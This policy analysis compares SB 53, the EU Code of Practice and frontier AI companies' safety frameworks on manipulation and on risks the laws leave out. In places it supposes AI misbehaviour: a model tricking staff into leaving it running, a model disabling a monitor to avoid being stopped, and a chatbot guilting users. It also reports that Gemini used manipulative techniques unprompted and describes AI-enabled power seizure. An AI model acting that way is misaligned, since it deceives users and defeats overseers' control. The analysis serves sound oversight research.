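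Under SB 53, a disagreement about drafting became a possible violation of the law. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. A company that honestly misread its own unclear sentence might qualify for the law's good-faith exception for false statements, but that exception doesn't cover the separate duty to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the sentence required, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether to favour what the company intended or how an outsider would read it.

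OpenAI might have been legally safer if it had called the condition a change, since the law lets companies weaken their frameworks openly. Calling it a clarification committed OpenAI to the position that the condition had always been part of the framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires only that a company choose its own plan, follow it and be honest about it.

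California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face break-in and relies on older laws, so it is unlikely to settle what the framework required in February.

The compliance framework that OpenAI published in May makes a repeat of the dispute less likely, because its section on safeguards doesn't tie any particular safeguard to any tier. It promises only measures that suit the model's capabilities and use. The introduction identifies this document alone as the framework that California's law requires. A critic could still argue that the more specific promises in OpenAI's voluntary framework remain binding, because the introduction also says that the two frameworks "together describe" the company's practices.

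## Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the only specified risk in the Code that is not on California's list. A model could swing an election by deceiving voters without killing anyone or damaging property, and California's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover that. Google tests for manipulation before releasing a model, OpenAI prefers to look for it after release, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon leave it out of their published frameworks.

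### Manipulation, persuasion and misinformation

The Code's definition, the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", includes persuasion among the means but leaves open where acceptable persuasion ends.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion instead offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. For example, a chatbot persuades rationally when it explains an investment fund's fees and risks, but it manipulates if it invents a midnight deadline, even if the fund is a good one.

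Misinformation is false content, whatever its purpose. A model that gets the date of an election wrong spreads misinformation without trying to influence anyone. A model can also manipulate people with true statements, for instance by dwelling on a real but very rare side effect until a patient is too frightened to weigh it against the benefits. Misinformation and manipulation overlap in deception, where the manipulator deliberately creates a false belief.

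Article 5 of the AI Act also bans some manipulative practices outright, covering AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only to practices that cause "significant harm" or are likely to. It binds whoever supplies or uses the system, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model. The Code requires the model's developer to do that testing before anyone is harmed.

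Suppose a campaign group uses a model in one of three ways. The table shows whether each text covers the case:

| Text | A chatbot misleads two million voters, one conversation at a time | The model writes misleading posts, which the group's staff spread | A chatbot misleads one finance minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | yes | yes | unclear |
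| Google, critical level | if the harm is severe | probably not | if the harm is severe |
| AI Act, Article 5 | if significant harm is likely | unclear | if significant harm is likely |
| SB 53 | no | no | no |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each focus on a different part of the Code's definition. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and "other coordinated campaigns", which do not fit the minister's case well. Google DeepMind requires the model to change people "over the course of interactions with the model", which seems to exclude people who read posts produced with the model but never use it themselves.

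Manipulation can still fall under SB 53 if it leads to something on the law's list. If an unsupervised model talked someone into a mass shooting, the incident might qualify, because in California a person who encourages a murder can be guilty of it. A model that tricked its developer's staff into leaving it running might count as evading control. In both cases, the harm would also have to exceed the law's thresholds.

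### OpenAI drops persuasion and brings it back

OpenAI once addressed manipulation before regulators did. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. It defined four levels of persuasion risk, from models whose writing was no more persuasive than poor human writing to models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1 "Medium", the second-lowest level.

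OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025, explaining that the framework was for severe harms and persuasion didn't meet its criteria. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

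OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its risk categories follows from its definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A stolen election is not in itself any of these, so the removal is little evidence of how persuasive OpenAI thought its models were.

OpenAI returned to the subject thirteen months later in its Frontier Governance Framework, which defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". The phrase comes from the Code, but OpenAI left out the words "or beliefs". A campaign that convinced a million people that an election was rigged would distort their beliefs at once, but might not distort their behaviour until the next election. OpenAI's mention of manipulating "public opinion" probably brings this case back within the definition.

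OpenAI gives harmful manipulation a heading and a single paragraph, without the table of three tiers that each of the other three risks has. It calls its approach "exploratory" because the risk area is so new. The paragraph refers to "this risk tier" but lists no tiers.

Newness is a weak explanation because OpenAI had published four levels of persuasion almost two and a half years earlier. It may have decided that those levels weren't useful, since comparing a model's writing with human writing reveals little about how much harm the model would do. That would be a reasonable explanation, but OpenAI doesn't give it.

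The missing table also matters legally because the Code requires capability tiers for manipulation, as it does for the other specified risks. The full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain these tiers. If it doesn't, OpenAI probably doesn't meet the requirement.

### Google's exploratory threshold

Google added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn et al.), five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and if severe harm could reasonably result. The April 2026 version keeps this wording and still labels the level exploratory.

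For a model at this level, Google DeepMind recommends Security level 2+, the same as for its critical levels on weapons and cyberattacks. It sees a case against security measures that would seriously hold back innovation, because harm from manipulation develops more slowly and society can defend itself.

This is reasonable for a campaign that shifts opinion over several years, because journalists and researchers have time to expose it, but less convincing for one in the last two days before an election. Social defences also depend on people noticing the manipulation, and the Code's definition focuses particularly on influence that people can't reasonably detect.

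Google classifies manipulation as misuse, so its threshold concerns people who use a model to manipulate others. But a companion chatbot might learn, without being asked, to make lonely users feel guilty for logging off. Because this case involves no threat actor, it would presumably belong under misalignment, but Google's levels for misalignment and AI research measure stealth, situational awareness and research ability, not what the model does to its users.

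### Anthropic and the others

Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework didn't mention manipulation. Its transparency page, last updated on 23 July 2026, describes the same framework in nearly the same words but includes harmful manipulation among the risks. Anthropic most likely added the risk in the first half of 2026, as the date neared when the European Commission could start enforcing the AI Act's duties. The framework may also have included it from the start, and the announcement left it out.

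Anthropic refers to a tiered system for all the framework's risks, but doesn't describe the tiers for manipulation on that page. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no manipulation threshold, though the company lists election integrity among the risks it assesses outside that policy. As with cyber offence, Anthropic's commitment on manipulation is in the legal document rather than the voluntary one.

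xAI named manipulation in June 2026, when it adopted the Code's four risks. The risk is not on the lists in Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, which date from February 2025, five months before the final Code. Both companies have since signed the Code, so for any model it covers they have to assess manipulation whether or not their older documents mention it. Meta's framework of April 2026 doesn't include manipulation either, and the Code's list doesn't bind Meta, which refused to sign.

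This pattern suggests that the Code is the main reason most of these companies cover the risk. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI included manipulation in its June 2026 proposal for US federal law. Google is a partial exception. It has put considerable work into measuring manipulation, but its threshold too came after the Code.

### Google's test before releasing Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested one model against the threshold. It recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 discussed a topic with a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given manipulative techniques to use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. Google measured how much people's opinions changed, and whether they would sign a petition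 or donate to a related cause.

On most measures, the Gemini models changed people's beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro did not do significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a test of this size could miss a modest improvement. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near its alert threshold. The report doesn't state where that threshold lies, so readers can't tell how close the model came.

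Google also counted how often the models used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. This increase had little effect on the threshold assessment, which Google bases mainly on whether people change their minds. That choice makes sense for a threshold about misuse, but an increase in unrequested manipulation is the kind of tendency that signatories to the Code are supposed to consider as a source of risk.

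Outside testers instead sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Their test is closer to OpenAI's concern that someone could use a model to produce propaganda, but it did not measure whether anyone would believe what the model wrote.

### Nine studies with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, on a larger scale. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Google DeepMind (2026) presented the work as a simulation of misuse in high-stakes settings.

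Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive or make things up. The rest read one-sided cards. The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again.

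Participants then decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US). In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a smaller bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. In health, they could ask for advice about a food supplement and trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

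The table shows where the conversations had a significantly different effect from the cards:

| Subject | Strengthened an existing opinion | Reversed an opinion | Petition or request for advice | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | both models more | both models more | both models more | no difference |
| Finance | both models more, and the manipulative one most | both models more | no difference | both models more |
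| Health | the model told not to deceive did worse than the cards | the manipulative model more | no difference | no difference |

A good result in one subject therefore doesn't show that a model is safe in another. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the conversations may have worked well in finance because they helped people engage with technical details. In health, the model's built-in caution may have made it dull, and the cards, which looked like reviews by other users, were unusually persuasive.

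Results also varied by country, with people in India responding differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the places where they expect people to use it. This finding is awkward for the Code because none of the three countries is in the EU.

The researchers also had another AI model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of those from the model told not to deceive. Yet the model told to manipulate was no better at changing people's opinions on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, and attacks on an opposing group with more. These associations are tentative because the researchers didn't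 correct for the number of comparisons they made.

### What a change of opinion shows

These experiments measure persuasion better than they measure manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to honest arguments in the same conversation rather than to manipulation. They also cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that models persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts. If so, a model that is simply good at explaining things could cross a threshold based on changes of opinion.

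The Code refers to personalized targeting, but studies disagree about how much it increases persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring messages to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, whereas Matz and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that it made them significantly more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues think the two groups may have meant different things by personalization. A signatory can't yet assume that a model without access to personal data is safe, or that one with access is much more dangerous.

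A count of reversed opinions also can't show by itself whether a model has reached Google's critical level, which requires the model to change beliefs "substantially". The studies count a move from 49 to 51 on the scale as a reversal, but not a move from 5 to 45, which is 20 times as large.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied conversations in which a model tried to manipulate people. In a repeat of the main experiment with 115 participants and Gemini 2.5 Flash, participants' beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points on the study's scale. This is an average of absolute changes, so it counts movement away from the model's position the same as movement towards it.

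Both groups of researchers measured beliefs soon after the conversation, so the results may overstate lasting influence. They may also understate the danger. *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided high-stakes harms to protect its participants. Akbulut and colleagues couldn't ethically cause real harm, and they also left out voice, video, companionship and romance. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for a year may be much easier to manipulate than a paid volunteer who has just started using one.

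The harm a model could do also depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose a chatbot changes one vote in every 500 conversations. Even a study with 10,000 participants would probably miss an effect that small. But if the chatbot talked to two million voters, it would change 4,000 votes, enough to decide a close election.

### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

OpenAI mainly argues that many manipulation risks belong to deployed systems rather than models. It believes that measures such as monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing beforehand. A persuasive essay might be homework or part of a foreign influence operation, and the developer may not be able to tell which from the text alone. It often can if it sees 300 linked accounts asking for the same essay in different voices.

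The experiments partly support this view. If results vary by subject and country, no single test before release can establish how a model will affect people everywhere. The example of the 4,000 votes also supports this view, because a chatbot's reach depends on the product and its users. Akbulut and colleagues didn't test using a model to write material for influence campaigns, OpenAI's main example.

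But the Code doesn't let a signatory choose between the two. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) reproduces the principle that the safety chapter is for providers of models, not of AI systems. That principle also requires attention to context, including the systems a model is likely to become part of, so it helps OpenAI less than it might seem to. A developer has to assess the model with its probable uses in mind. The Code also calls model evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the period before release.

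Signatories recognize that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. Companies now have less reason to object that nobody has a good test for manipulation, as they fairly could have when the Code appeared in July 2025. Google has tested a model on hundreds of people before releasing it, and its researchers have published their method for others to use. The test is imperfect, but OpenAI sets tiers for biological weapons even though the tests for those are imperfect too.

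A developer can't monitor a model after someone steals it, or after the developer releases the weights for anyone to download. It may also see little of what happens when a business customer builds the model into a private product. Even where monitoring works, the developer may discover a manipulation campaign only after people have voted.

The AI Office has since discussed the use of evidence from after release at the Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. According to the European Commission, the Code's signatories set up the taskforce so that they would apply the Code consistently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that at the 17 July meeting, the AI Office explained how information about real use can contribute to assessments of systemic risk and "complement" evaluations before deployment. CADE doesn't mention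 manipulation in particular. Still, the word "complement" supports OpenAI's interest in monitoring, but not the use of monitoring to replace those evaluations.

The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company go further with its own models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. According to CADE, the AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. The clauses could matter a good deal for manipulation because persuasive models are already widely available. Google's rule about rivals' public models could likewise give the company little reason to restrain its own persuasive model.

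OpenAI could combine the two kinds of evidence without waiting for a better laboratory test. It already uses what it learns from deployed models in its risk assessments, and it investigates influence operations that use its products. Before releasing a new model, it could have the model attempt the work of operations it has caught, in a controlled setting, and compare the results with those of the model the operators used. OpenAI could then define a tier to cover, for example, a model that lets five people run a campaign that used to take 50.

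## Risks outside the laws or the companies' documents

Some dangers of frontier models fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, the companies' documents, or both. The harm may consist of many small events, or involve no casualties or lost property. It may come from a crime that isn't on California's list. People in authority may use a model to seize power. There may also be risks that the Code invites signatories to look for but none of them has named.

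The gaps in California's definition exist in other states too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared six state bills with the Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All six bills covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed by AI with little human control, and most added loss of control. None covered as wide a range of harms as the EU's approach, which includes rights violations and environmental damage.

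Developers don't have to assess risks outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and they are freer in what they say about them. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 bars materially false statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. A company that falsely claimed its chatbot was safe for depressed teenagers wouldn't break that rule, although California's Unfair Competition Law could apply.

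### Harm spread over many events

Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. In one lawsuit, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager, alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and contributes to the suicide of one in five million of them each year. That is 100 deaths a year, about twice California's threshold, but each is a separate incident, so they can't be combined to meet it. Even without the single-incident rule, the law wouldn't cover these deaths, because talking to people is not on its list of conduct. The list includes murder, but California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime.

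The Code could more easily cover this kind of harm, and gives public mental health as an example of what signatories should consider. A signatory could still argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, because much older chatbots also flattered their users. But one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described suicide and psychosis as cases where efforts to align models with their users arguably work "too well". If models become more dangerous to vulnerable people as they get better at pleasing them, the risk grows with capability.

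None of the compliance frameworks lists suicide, self-harm or the encouragement of users' delusions as a risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company publishes under its voluntary policy, assigns these harms to separate research on safeguards.

California has a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. It requires operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue. But the law applies to the chatbot's operator, which may not be the company that developed the model, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model before releasing it. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and medically recognized psychological harm, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

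### Harm without casualties or lost property

Suppose a company that screens job applicants uses a frontier model to work out who wrote ten million anonymous posts on health forums, then sells the names to employers. Nobody is injured, though someone might argue that the victims have lost intangible property. Even then, the company directed the model throughout, and exposing people's secrets isn't on California's list.

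Privacy is one of the Code's examples, and the case for treating identification by writing style as a systemic risk is stronger than the case for discrimination. Weaker models also discriminate, but they probably couldn't match the writing styles of millions of strangers accurately enough to identify them.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the screening company. It restricts the use of health data and requires the company to assess in advance any use likely to put people's rights at high risk. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents some control over what larger businesses do with their personal information. Neither law requires the model's developer to measure how well the model can identify anonymous people, though only the developer can do so before thousands of customers have access to it.

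Other laws on rights and democracy also mostly apply to the businesses that use a model. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act applies to an employer whose hiring software discriminates, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on elections.

### Power seized by people in authority

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. A leader with enough capable AI agents might no longer need their cooperation. For example, a president might use agents to run the police, the tax office and the state broadcaster, replace every official who objects, and cancel the next election, all without bloodshed or property damage.

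California's definition wouldn't cover this takeover even without its exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government. The takeover causes no casualties, and the model is neither unsupervised nor evading control, since it does exactly what its user wants. The exclusion covers only lawful activity, so it wouldn't apply if the takeover was unconstitutional.

The exclusion changes the result in fewer cases than it appears to. If an autonomous weapon lawfully kills 60 enemy soldiers, the killing probably falls outside item (B) already, because it wouldn't be murder if committed by a human. The exclusion matters more for unsupervised cyber operations, since (B) covers even lawful cyberattacks.

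A developer has to assess risks in advance, but courts may take years to decide whether a government acted lawfully. A president who planned to misuse emergency powers would presumably have a legal opinion supporting the plan, and a developer could cite that opinion as a reason to leave the risk out of its assessment.

The definition can leave out military uses of AI that kill many people. The Future of Life Institute describes a strike in the US campaign against Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the company's system had been used, but that a human had made the final decision. If so, that human decision puts the strike outside (B), whether or not the strike was lawful.

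Anthropic comes closest to naming the risk that people will use AI to seize power. Its Risk Report warns that automated research could disrupt the balance of power "within and between nations" even if humans remain in control. The two measures it lists for this risk are monitoring what its models can do in research and checking whether they have dangerous goals. Checking the models' goals does not help if the people in charge have the dangerous goals. The report also considers sabotage of decisions inside major governments, but in that scenario the AI manipulates the officials.

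Companies have limited governments' use of their models mainly through contracts and usage rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal was costly, which makes it good evidence that such limits can matter. But they are not very stable, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

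The Code gives concentration of power as an example of a possible systemic risk, which could include a takeover by a company's own executives. The Code's reach over governments is limited because the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Constitution and the federal law against seditious conspiracy apply to a coup, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of troops to enforce domestic law. But none of these laws requires an AI developer to find out whether its model would help with a coup.

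### Crimes missing from California's list

Suppose a power company lets a model run its inspection drones without supervision. The model classifies dry brush as a hazard to the lines and burns it off. The fire destroys $3 billion of homes, but everyone escapes. If a human did this deliberately, it could be arson. Arson isn't among the crimes listed in California's SB 53, so this risk isn't catastrophic under the law.

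One death could change the result, because California generally treats a killing during arson as murder, which is on the list. The property damage would then meet the harm threshold, and the death would meet the conduct test. The case would also qualify under item (C) if the model had switched off a monitor to avoid being stopped. The July 2025 draft would have covered the fire even without the death or the disabled monitor, since it included any serious felony.

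Financial crimes are another omission. An unsupervised trading model might move prices by placing large orders that it plans to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, is a federal crime under the Commodity Exchange Act, but it isn't obviously theft. California's law also excludes the victims' losses if they come from a fall in the value of their shares.

California's Penal Code covers arson, but a model can't be guilty of it, and the power company's staff would be guilty only if they acted maliciously or recklessly. The homeowners could sue for negligence. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory could treat the fire as a major accident and the spoofing as a threat to economic security, two of the examples signatories must draw on.

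OpenAI copied California's four crimes into its own definition of loss of control, so its definition has the same omissions. The omissions may matter little in practice, because a model that can run a fleet of drones for weeks would probably reach the same tier of autonomy whether it was likely to commit arson or theft. But someone writing test scenarios from the definition would have no reason to include arson.

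### What companies have done with the Code's open track

The Code requires signatories to look for systemic risks beyond the four it specifies. The table shows what the signatories' public documents, and Meta's, contain. The entries on Anthropic's, Google's, Meta's and xAI's processes are based on the Future of Life Institute's summaries.

| Document | Risks named beyond the four | Process for finding new ones |
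|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | none | literature reviews, consultation with experts, internal research, monitoring of released models, investigation of incidents |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | none | internal research, with input from outside experts, industry bodies and governments "where appropriate" |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | AI research automation, which the Code treats as a source of risk | considers a wide range of risks in its research and keeps assessing whether to add areas |
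| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | physical autonomy, as an emerging area | workshops with experts, then new tests for any new threat they identify |
| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (June 2026) | none | no explicit process in the August 2025 version |

Microsoft's and Amazon's older frameworks add only research automation.

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, is therefore the only company with a clear addition. Even that addition is arguable, because a robot that people can't stop would also count as loss of control. Meta's process is the most specific in the table, but a new risk has to pass a demanding test, much like OpenAI's for its Tracked Categories. A slow decline in public mental health would probably fail, because its effects are neither immediate nor impossible to remedy.

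Anthropic and OpenAI both define systemic risk in terms that leave room for additional risks. OpenAI writes that its definition "currently addresses" four categories, and Anthropic's definition uses the phrase "including but not limited to" before its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI also promises to review the adequacy of its framework at least once a year, taking account of new capabilities and of incidents across the industry. But neither company explains what evidence would lead it to add a category, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic specifies no measures for identifying new kinds of risk before it releases a model.

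No signatory has committed in its public framework to treating a fifth risk as systemic. This doesn't show that any of them has broken the Code, which requires signatories to search for risks separately for each model and report on the search to the AI Office. Anthropic, for example, may have considered privacy and rejected it for good reasons in a report that the public can't see.

xAI's omission is the hardest to defend. The Code's examples include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to produce abuse material on a large scale and to "nudify" people, including minors. The company could reply that far simpler software has produced such images for years, so the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. That may be right as a reading of the Act, but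 it is a strange reason for leaving out a harm linked to the company's own product.

Other laws cover such images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the spread of illegal content. Both laws mainly deal with images that already exist.

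METR's sample framework shows how a company could use the open track. The August 2025 version lists freedom of expression, economic security, concentration of power and non-human welfare among the risks to review. Under this version, the developer also explains in its model cards which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each. In November, METR revised the sample to also cover SB 53 and removed those examples from the passage on reviewing risks, leaving only the EU AI Act's five general types.

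### What outside assessments found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and took their criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

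Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk identification was 16%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored only 47% for identification, compared with 75% for governance. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They listed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence but had no process for detecting threats outside them.

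The study predates all the 2026 documents, so its scores describe the voluntary policies that companies had before they wrote or revised their documents for the two laws. For a list of the policies, Stelling and colleagues refer readers to METR, whose December 2025 list includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

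The scores also measure only whether a commitment appears in the text, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company that searched carefully for new risks but didn't write about it would score badly. The benchmark is also debatable, because it comes from earlier work by Siméon Campos and colleagues, and Campos co-wrote the study, so SaferAI was partly measuring how closely companies follow its own proposal. Still, the near-zero scores on unknown risks don't depend much on the choice of benchmark, since the companies could have earned some credit by briefly describing a process.

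The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index used newer texts and a different method. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and gave the companies letter grades in six areas. The experts decided how much weight to give each of the 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Risk identification was one of four indicators under "safety frameworks" and was not graded separately.

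| Company | Main texts assessed | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2; Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | C | C+ |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1; Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | D | D- |

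The "risk assessment" grades cover the testing that companies actually did on their main models. One reviewer in that area complained of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and "no discussion of how risks are chosen", and thought the companies' focus was out of touch with real risks, including deaths.

The grades for OpenAI and xAI are a poor guide to how the companies responded to the laws. OpenAI published its compliance framework on 28 May, six days before the cut-off, but the institute's framework comparison lists only the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't track manipulation. The xAI text was already out of date because the company had replaced it in December 2025.

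The two assessments also overlap, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. Both assessments found that companies identify risks poorly, but their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent findings would be.

### Narrow lists and broad ones

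One argument for a short list is that companies and regulators need to know exactly what the duty covers. This argument gets stronger as enforcement gets tougher, because if an agency can act against a company for missing a risk, the company can fairly ask for a precise list. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law includes both tests for a "defined set of catastrophic risks" and an agency with the authority to act on the results. There is also a political argument, since CSIS found that the most demanding American bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

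Defenders of short lists also point to other laws. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). They see little sense in criticizing SB 53 for ignoring companion chatbots when the same legislature passed a separate law about them. This argument is convincing for harms that depend mostly on the product, but less so for the ability to identify anonymous people, which comes with the model and is available to every customer.

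Anthropic defends its short list of risks by arguing that concentrating on a few will produce better safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin", and that some of these safeguards will also help with other risks. It chooses threats by weighing the size and likelihood of the damage, whether AI clearly adds to the danger, and whether such attacks have precedent. It also gives more weight to preventing threats that would come with little early warning.

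The first of these criteria doesn't clearly favour rare disasters. Anthropic sometimes estimates expected damage by multiplying each harm by its probability. By that measure, the 100 suicides a year in the earlier example are as bad as a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an attack that kills a million people (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100). The criterion about early warning distinguishes the two more clearly. A company can learn from the first suicides and change its chatbot within weeks, while the first sign of an engineered pandemic might come too late. That is a good reason to put more effort into preventing the pandemic, but it doesn't justify leaving self-harm out of a framework.

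Evaluation methods are a further constraint, because nobody has a good test for whether a model will concentrate power, and a duty to run one might produce little more than paperwork. Some other missing risks are easier to test for. A developer can test whether its model will produce a fake nude of a real person more easily than whether it would help with a nerve agent. In their joint letter on the Code's third draft, published by CDT (2025), rights groups quoted an international scientific report on AI safety that described scams and non-consensual intimate images as "already well established" harms.

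Critics of short lists reply that companies don't test for risks they don't name. The Future of Life Institute's findings give this some support. Meta's framework leaves out manipulation, and the reviewers noted that its testing did too. xAI doesn't name research automation, and the reviewers found no data on it. But companies may instead be leaving risks out because they don't plan to test for them.

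In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wondered whether Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from its voluntary policy because its models would now pass every test of that ability. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the company stopped listing the danger just as it became real.

Anthropic's work on self-harm is a counterexample to the critics' claim, because the company studies the risk without naming it in either framework. If Anthropic dropped cyber offence from its compliance framework, SB 53 would require it to publish the change and a justification, but it could stop its self-harm work without publishing either.

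A company could answer much of the criticism without taking on many new duties. Anthropic, unlike most developers, has published its criteria for choosing threats, but it has publicly applied them only to the four threats it kept. It could add a page applying the same criteria to self-harm, privacy and concentration of power.
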